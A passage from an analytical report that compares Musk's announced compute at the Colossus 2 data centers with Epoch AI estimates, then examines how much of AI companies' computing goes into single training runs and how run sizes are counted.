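That is a third of the advertised number, and the calculation is generous because it leaves out the cooling that networking and other IT equipment needs. Epoch AI said that the site could not have run 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Its cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, but even twice the estimated capacity, 700 megawatts, would have supported only about 367,000 GPUs.

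The number of chips running was probably even lower. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 278,000 H100e and 239 megawatts of IT power on January 13. This corresponds to the first cluster of 110,000 GB200s, a fifth of the advertised total. Using Musk's figure in the hardware formula that month would have overestimated the site's training capacity about fivefold.

The company's closest thing to a reply was SpaceX's prospectus in May, which says the second cluster, with 220 megawatts, took 64 days to bring online. Epoch AI matches this cluster to an image from April 6. The prospectus puts the combined total for both Colossus sites at 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, ten weeks after Musk claimed that much for one of them.

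Epoch AI's forecasts were also too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, and in January it moved the date to May. Its current timeline puts the site at 490 megawatts of IT power in early April, well short of a gigawatt of facility power, and at 946 megawatts of IT power by June 15, well past a gigawatt of facility power.

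The June estimate relies partly on SpaceX's statement to investors that the next phase would add more than 400 megawatts, for a total of about 830 megawatts of server power. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the electricity supply about 900. Both figures are slightly below the 946 megawatts Epoch adopted, but the differences are well within the usual error.

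### What SpaceX counts

SpaceX now reports a quarterly figure for "nameplate compute draw", the number of GPUs installed in its data centers multiplied by the power each one needs. The figure leaves out cooling and other overhead, so it is close to IT power. SpaceX states that the figure doesn't measure actual consumption or use, so a GPU counts once it is installed, even if nobody has switched it on.

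Compute capacity was 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025, according to Bavto (2026), and 1.4 gigawatts a year later, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the total for September 30. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined.

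| Date | SpaceX's nameplate figure (MW) | Epoch AI's IT power for both sites (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 400 | 278 | 122 |
| March 31, 2026 | 1,000 | 830 (April 6) | 170 |
| June 30, 2026 | 1,400 | 1,286 | 114 |
| September 30, 2026 | 1,700 | 1,286 | 414 |

SpaceX's figure is higher every time. The first three differences are fairly similar, and the fourth is much larger. Some of the difference could come from rounding, chips at smaller data centers, or chips that SpaceX had installed but could not yet power.

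Epoch AI's 300-megawatt increase for Colossus 2 in November closes most of the gap, bringing the two sites to 1,586 megawatts, again 114 below SpaceX's September figure. This suggests that Epoch AI counted the extra chips about two months late and that SpaceX had installed them by the end of September. Colossus 2 may therefore have passed a gigawatt of IT power by then.

### Batteries, turbines and the next doubling

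The dispute in late 2026 is about electricity. In mid-May, Colossus 2 had no utility power, according to Cleanview. It relied on about 59 gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts. Mississippi had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, but none was in place. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that 69 temporary turbines were operating in July.

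SpaceXAI has also been installing Tesla's Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. Canary Media counted 720 of them in an image from July 11, though neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI confirmed the number. SemiAnalysis has since counted 1,377. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the batteries under installation at 5.9 gigawatt-hours and says this could soon be the largest such system in the world. If that total covers the same 1,377 batteries, each holds about 4.3 megawatt-hours.

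SemiAnalysis has also discussed a possible power gap of more than 300 megawatts at the site. A rough calculation gives a similar result. It uses Epoch AI's late-November figure of 1,246 megawatts of IT power, a typical ratio of 1.3 between facility and IT power, and the turbine capacity in May:

power needed = 1,246 × 1.3 ≈ 1,620 MW

shortfall = 1,620 − 1,300 ≈ 320 MW

The shortfall would be about 200 megawatts with a ratio of 1.2 and 440 with a ratio of 1.4. The turbine figure is six months old, and SpaceXAI may have added turbines since. But the calculation assumes that every turbine runs at full output, with none in reserve.

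Batteries can't cover a permanent power shortfall, because they have to recharge. The full 5.9 gigawatt-hours could cover a 320-megawatt shortfall for about 18 hours. Batteries are better suited to short interruptions. Novaknown describes a plan under which the site could disconnect from the grid for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's power producer, asks customers to cut demand. Over four hours, the batteries could supply almost 1.5 gigawatts, nearly all of the site's demand.

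On November 29, Musk posted that a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA would bring Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not confirmed the amount, the date or the line. TVA's last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts, which would cover at least 30 percent of the estimated shortfall.

Musk has also forecast that the site's 1,246 megawatts will roughly double in about 30 days. Epoch AI projects a smaller increase, to 1,776 megawatts in March 2027. Musk expects more than twice that increase in about a quarter of the time. The 30 days had not ended by December 5.

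A doubling would add about 42 megawatts a day. The fastest growth on Epoch AI's timeline was between April 6 and June 15, when the site gained 456 megawatts, or 6.5 a day. But growth at a data center is uneven, and a large building could add several hundred megawatts at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX needs only about five months to build MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2, and about four to build Gun Range, just over the Mississippi line. But Epoch AI said in August that the site's third building, apparently MiniHard, would be complete in late February 2027. If SpaceX fills both buildings with chips in December, Musk's forecast is conceivable.

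Power is the bigger obstacle. The site's IT equipment would draw about 2.49 gigawatts, and the whole site would need roughly 3.2. The turbines counted in May and the full promised TVA connection would together supply 2.3 gigawatts. SpaceX would have to find the remaining 0.9 gigawatts elsewhere or leave some of the new chips idle.

Even Knuhtsen and colleagues, who are among the most confident outside analysts of SpaceX's plans, have found less power than the planned buildings would need. They identified more than 8 gigawatts of supply across all of Musk's sites, for more than 9 gigawatts of data centers. They wrote that SpaceX often finalizes the power supply during construction.

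### Why Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis rank sites differently

Musk's claim to have the first gigawatt cluster also depends on what xAI's rivals had. Two of the most detailed public trackers disagreed about this at the start of 2026. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) noted that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

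Epoch AI's list gave forecasts of when each site would reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis's list ranked sites by their estimated size at the time. SemiAnalysis also grouped campuses that fast networks could link for one training run. Google's groups around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, took the top two places in its ranking.

Combining campuses explains only part of the difference. The table applies a similar grouping to Epoch AI's estimates for January 2026.

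| Site or group | Owner | Computing capacity, January 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster | Google | 440,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 410,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 280,000 |
| Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion | Google | 240,000 |

Grouping moves Google's Ohio campuses up to second place, but New Carlisle stays first and the campuses around Omaha are last. SemiAnalysis must therefore have counted capacity that Epoch AI left out, some of it ordinary cloud computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus group had more than a gigawatt in total, of which about 500 megawatts was for AI. New Carlisle had roughly 600 megawatts of IT power at the time, judging by its usual ratio of computing capacity to power, so it would rank above Columbus only if non-AI capacity were excluded.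 Epoch AI's data may also be incomplete around Omaha, because its entry for Council Bluffs appears to cover only the eastern part of Google's campus there.

Data Center Richness described Epoch AI's threshold as a gigawatt of IT power, but Epoch AI defines it as a gigawatt of facility power, which is easier to reach.

Sources also disagree about which site was the first gigawatt data center. SemiAnalysis named Colossus 2 in September 2025, but this was a forecast based on xAI's turbine orders and the company's speed. On September 8, Epoch AI could see 121 chillers at the site, enough for about 200 megawatts, and no chips running. SemiAnalysis itself put the turbines installed or under construction at about 460 megawatts, with more than a gigawatt to come later.

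According to Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt of facility power a few weeks or months before Colossus 2. By March 23, 2026, New Carlisle had the equivalent of 690,000 H100 GPUs, which implies about 870 megawatts of IT power and slightly more than a gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt between April 6 and June 15.

That lead is too short to be conclusive. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, so it has to estimate New Carlisle in other ways. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch also assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. This is reasonable for most companies but could make its dates too late for a builder as fast as SpaceXAI. Companies also use "operational" differently, some to mean that a site is drawing power and others that a cluster is ready for work.

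### How late the capacity came

The table compares Musk's announcements with the dates when the capacity probably existed. For Colossus 2, it gives one date based on facility power, which is more favorable to Musk, and another based on IT power.

| Announcement | When the capacity came | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in training (July 2024) | September 2, 2024 | 6 weeks |
| 1 GW at Colossus 2 (January 2026) | by mid-June 2026 (facility power) | up to 5 months |
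| | late September to late November 2026 (IT power) | 8 to 10 months |
| 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 in April 2026 | late September to late November 2026 (facility power) | 5 to 7 months |
| | by March 2027 (IT power, projected) | up to 11 months |

IT power is probably the fairer measure for the gigawatt claim, because the servers for 550,000 GPUs would need about a gigawatt on their own. Epoch AI estimated in late November that the site had about 583,000 GPUs, more than xAI advertised.

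In the two cases where enough time has passed to judge, SpaceXAI built what Musk had announced, but he described it as running when much of it was still under construction. The delay was much longer at Colossus 2 than at Colossus 1, though Colossus 2 was about eight times as large by power.

Musk sometimes says outright that he doesn't expect to meet a target. On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, he set a goal of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but said, "I don't think we're going to achieve 20 GW", and expected closer to 15. His January post about Colossus 2 had no such qualification and used the present tense.

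## How much of a company's computing power goes into one model

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, but GPT-5, the flagship model it released that August, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 4×10^26 for GPT-4.5, a drop of about 85 percent. Estimating the size of GPT-5's training run from the growth in OpenAI's capacity would have wrongly suggested an increase.

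### Why GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's older figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, is probably too low because it was estimated from test scores. That method underestimates the computing power used to train a disappointing model, and Transformer reported that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. GPT-4.5's likely cost also supports the higher figure. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts its cost at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to have been slightly lower.

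The main reason for the drop was a change in method. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all the later stages. Around September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning models" made the later stages much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training produce a model as good as one that previously took $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test used to compare the models.

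The new methods let OpenAI make a better model with a smaller run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 mainly because it lacked time. The methods needed many experiments and specially prepared tasks, both of which take longer or cost more with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all of its gains came from later training.

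OpenAI was also short of chips. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, and another such jump would have required about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed chips for its users and experiments.

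In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. Training after pretraining could not keep producing gains with so little computation, because developers were expanding it so quickly. By one estimate, they could increase its computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining computation reaches the same amount as pretraining in eight months, and any further expansion adds substantially to the total for the run.

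The forecast was right by Epoch AI's own estimates. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained with 9.4×10^26 FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4.5 and about 16 times its estimate for GPT-5. Josh You also predicted that nobody would do a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. That prediction is harder to judge, because the estimate for Astra is only 6 percent below that level and its margin of error is much wider than 6 percent.

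The estimated size of OpenAI's largest training run grew about 45-fold in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, or about threefold a year. The company's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If both rates are right, OpenAI's largest runs have grown more slowly than its computing capacity.

### What the rest of the fleet does

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve users and the other half for research. Only part of the research capacity goes to the final runs that produce released models. Researchers also test new methods on smaller models before committing months of chip time to them, and they use existing models to write or grade training material.

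Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how large that part is at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each model's training:

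cost of run = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of each chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800s, at 25 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, would cost about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu did not know the actual utilization or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Because a company pays for computing before the model comes out, they compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period that began one quarter later.

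| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million went to the training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since the company disclosed what it paid other firms for computing but not the cost of its own hardware.

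A company that is catching up can copy methods that already work, so it might need fewer experiments and put more of its computing power into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right. If it is, SpaceXAI and Meta might put a larger share of their research chips into final runs than OpenAI does.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual operations are probably higher. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. Suppose that OpenAI's final runs achieved 35 percent utilization and everything else 15 percent:

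(0.096 × 35) ÷ (0.096 × 35 + 0.904 × 15) ≈ 20 percent

So a tenth of the spending could have paid for a fifth of the operations. The rest also includes spending on any large runs whose models the company never released, so a failed attempt at a record run would count as research.

Applied to a newer fleet, the OpenAI share gives a plausible size for a record run. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025:

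900,000 × 0.096 ≈ 86,000 H100e in use all year

86,000 × 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 350,000 H100e for 90 days

At 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, that would produce about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Astra. The exact match is a coincidence, since the 9.6 percent figure is from 2024 and covers all of that year's final runs. But the similarity means OpenAI could have trained Astra without giving final runs an unusually large share of its chips.

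Experiments are also requiring more computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation needed to develop each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year. OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than that, so it could run more such experiments each year and still have chips left for larger final runs.

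### Anthropic's small runs

Anthropic is a more recent example of a company with large spending and modest training runs. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), quotes the further detail that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

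A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-equivalent hours at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. It would cost about $107 million at the long-term rental price of $1.34 an hour. That is about 1.2 percent of the $8.9 billion that Downing reported as Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, and ten such runs would come to about 12 percent.

The disclosure doesn't rule out one or two much larger runs. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. The informal estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 could still be right, even though Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, was 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Either that figure is too high or most of Anthropic's 2026 models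 took less computation than Opus 4.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its research computing. The company estimates that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6 percent of this computing and research and development carried out by AI took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category corresponds to a final training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor such figures. This might eventually let outsiders check the size of the company's runs.

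### Utilization

A developer may give a model many chips and still get little training out of them. The Information reported that xAI's utilization had been around 11 percent in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble exceeding 40 percent, but called 11 percent "appallingly low".

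At 11 percent, 500,000 GPUs do about as much work as 157,000 at 35 percent. If a training run also operated at 11 percent, a job that takes 90 days at 35 percent would take 286 days, slightly longer than the practical limit of nine months.

It isn't clear that any large run was this inefficient. The Information attributed low utilization partly to researchers working in bursts, with quiet periods while they study the results. An average that includes those quiet periods would be lower than the utilization during a single long run. The memo is therefore better evidence about xAI's fleet than about the training of any one Grok model.

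Tom's Hardware attributes the low utilization to the mix of chips at Colossus 1. That can only partly explain it, because Colossus 1 held fewer than half of the 500,000 GPUs. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* also cites immature networking and software, and reports that xAI was aiming for 50 percent, with no date given. It puts Meta and Google at 43 to 46 percent. If SpaceXAI has since reached even 35 percent, it has more than tripled its effective computing power without buying more chips, and satellite images would not show the change.

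### How long runs last

The nine-month limit depends on how much a developer gains by waiting for better methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make computation three times as productive each year and that better hardware provides 1.35 times as much for the same money. Together, that is a gain of about 4.05-fold a year. For a run of d years that ends on a fixed date, the result is proportional to:

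d ÷ 4.05^d

This is highest when d = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 14 months.

Extending a training run from three months to six improves the result by about 40 percent, but extending it from six months to 8.6 adds only 6 percent, and a full year is slightly worse than six months. A developer can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting. If better methods were the only reason to wait, the best length would be about 11 months.

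Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in run size since 2018. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the leading runs will reach the limit on training length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need more or faster chips to keep runs growing at the same rate.

There is little evidence about recent runs. Musk announced on May 25, 2026 that SpaceXAI had finished training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*. He evidently meant pretraining, since reinforcement learning was due to start within days. If this was one of the seven models that Musk said on April 8 were in training, its pretraining lasted at least 47 days. The model is probably Grok 4.5, which has the same number of parameters and came out in July. In that case,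 about seven weeks passed between the end of pretraining and the release, and SpaceXAI may have used far fewer chips in that time.

### One site and one run

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e. Suppose that SpaceXAI gives a quarter of the site to one model for 90 days, at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers:

368,750 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.9×10^26 FLOP

Now take 100,000 GB200s, close to the number that OpenAI's president gave for Astra, and run them for 120 days:

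100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35 × 10,368,000 ≈ 9.1×10^26 FLOP

Those GB200s equal about 253,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 is nearly six times as large, but the two runs differ by less than 10 percent. The table shows the effect of changing SpaceXAI's share of the site or its utilization.

| Chips used for one model | Days | Utilization | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Colossus 2 | 90 | 35% | 4.0×10^27 |
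| All of Colossus 2 | 90 | 11% | 1.2×10^27 |
| A quarter of Colossus 2 | 90 | 35% | 9.9×10^26 |
| A quarter of Colossus 2 | 90 | 11% | 3.1×10^26 |
| 100,000 GB200s | 120 | 35% | 9.1×10^26 |

The results for the site range from a third of the size of the GB200 run to more than four times its size, yet satellite photos would look the same in every case. The top row is unrealistic while SpaceXAI rents out part of the site. A quarter of the site is near the low end of what SpaceXAI seems to have kept for itself, judging by its tenants' rental fees, and it would still need some of those chips to serve users and run experiments.

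### What to count as one run

Two people who know exactly what a developer's chips did could still disagree about the size of the run.

Number format is one reason, because halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. At the same utilization, the 100,000 GB200s would perform 9.1×10^26 operations in 120 days with 16-bit numbers, 1.8×10^27 with 8-bit and 3.6×10^27 with 4-bit. Epoch AI counts operations in every format equally.

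This rule is reasonable when researchers know the number of parameters and tokens, because the model then requires the same number of operations in any format. When they know only the chips and the training time, a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the total. The estimate for Astra is 1.9 times the one for Grok 4. If OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and Epoch AI assumed 8-bit ones, correcting the mistake would put Astra slightly below Grok 4. Correcting the opposite mistake would raise Astra's total to almost four times Grok 4's.

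Reinforcement learning counts toward the total, which Our World in Data describes as pretraining plus finetuning. Its compute is difficult to measure because generating attempts at tasks uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If the GB200s spent half of the 120 days on reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the total would fall from 9.1×10^26 to 5.8×10^26 FLOP, not far above Grok 4's total.

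Developers' statements seldom show how much computing power went into a model. xAI said it used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, according to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 1 percent as much computation as its pretraining, Grok 4's took only a tenth as much as Grok 3's pretraining. If it took 10 percent, Grok 4's took as much as all of Grok 3's pretraining.

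Epoch AI also points out that computation improves a model more in some stages than in others, so even a correct total combines operations of unequal value.

Computation for generating training data is a harder case, and Epoch AI has raised the question without settling it. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company trained Grok 4.6 for longer, using a dataset generated by AI. Suppose that a large model with one trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a smaller one. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the writing takes:

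2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2×10^25 FLOP

If the smaller model's own training takes 10^26 FLOP, counting the computation used to write its training data raises its total by a fifth. Counting the larger model's training as well would raise it much more. If the larger model took as much computation as Astra, the smaller one's total would exceed 10^27 FLOP, putting it above the larger model. This matters particularly for Anthropic, because if it used a larger model to write training data for its other Claude models, Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP may leave out much of the computation behind them.

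The last choice is how to count models that share a base. Epoch AI includes the base's pretraining in the total for each model built on it. Suppose pretraining a base takes 4×10^25 FLOP and a developer makes three models from it, using another 10^25 FLOP for each. Each model's total is 5×10^25 FLOP, and the three totals add up to 1.5×10^26, but the developer's chips performed only 7×10^25 operations. Denain and Wu avoid this double counting when they compare training with a company's spending.

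The rule could also change which run ranks first. Grok 4 has about as many parameters as Grok 3, whose training took an estimated 4.64×10^26 FLOP in total. If xAI started from Grok 3's base, most of Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP came from training Grok 3. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, which suggests that at least some of the pretraining was new.

The same uncertainty applies to Astra, because Brockman declined to say whether OpenAI had pretrained a new model from scratch. If OpenAI hadn't, and Epoch AI based its estimate only on the 100,000 GPUs, the total should be higher than 9.4×10^26 under Epoch AI's rule.
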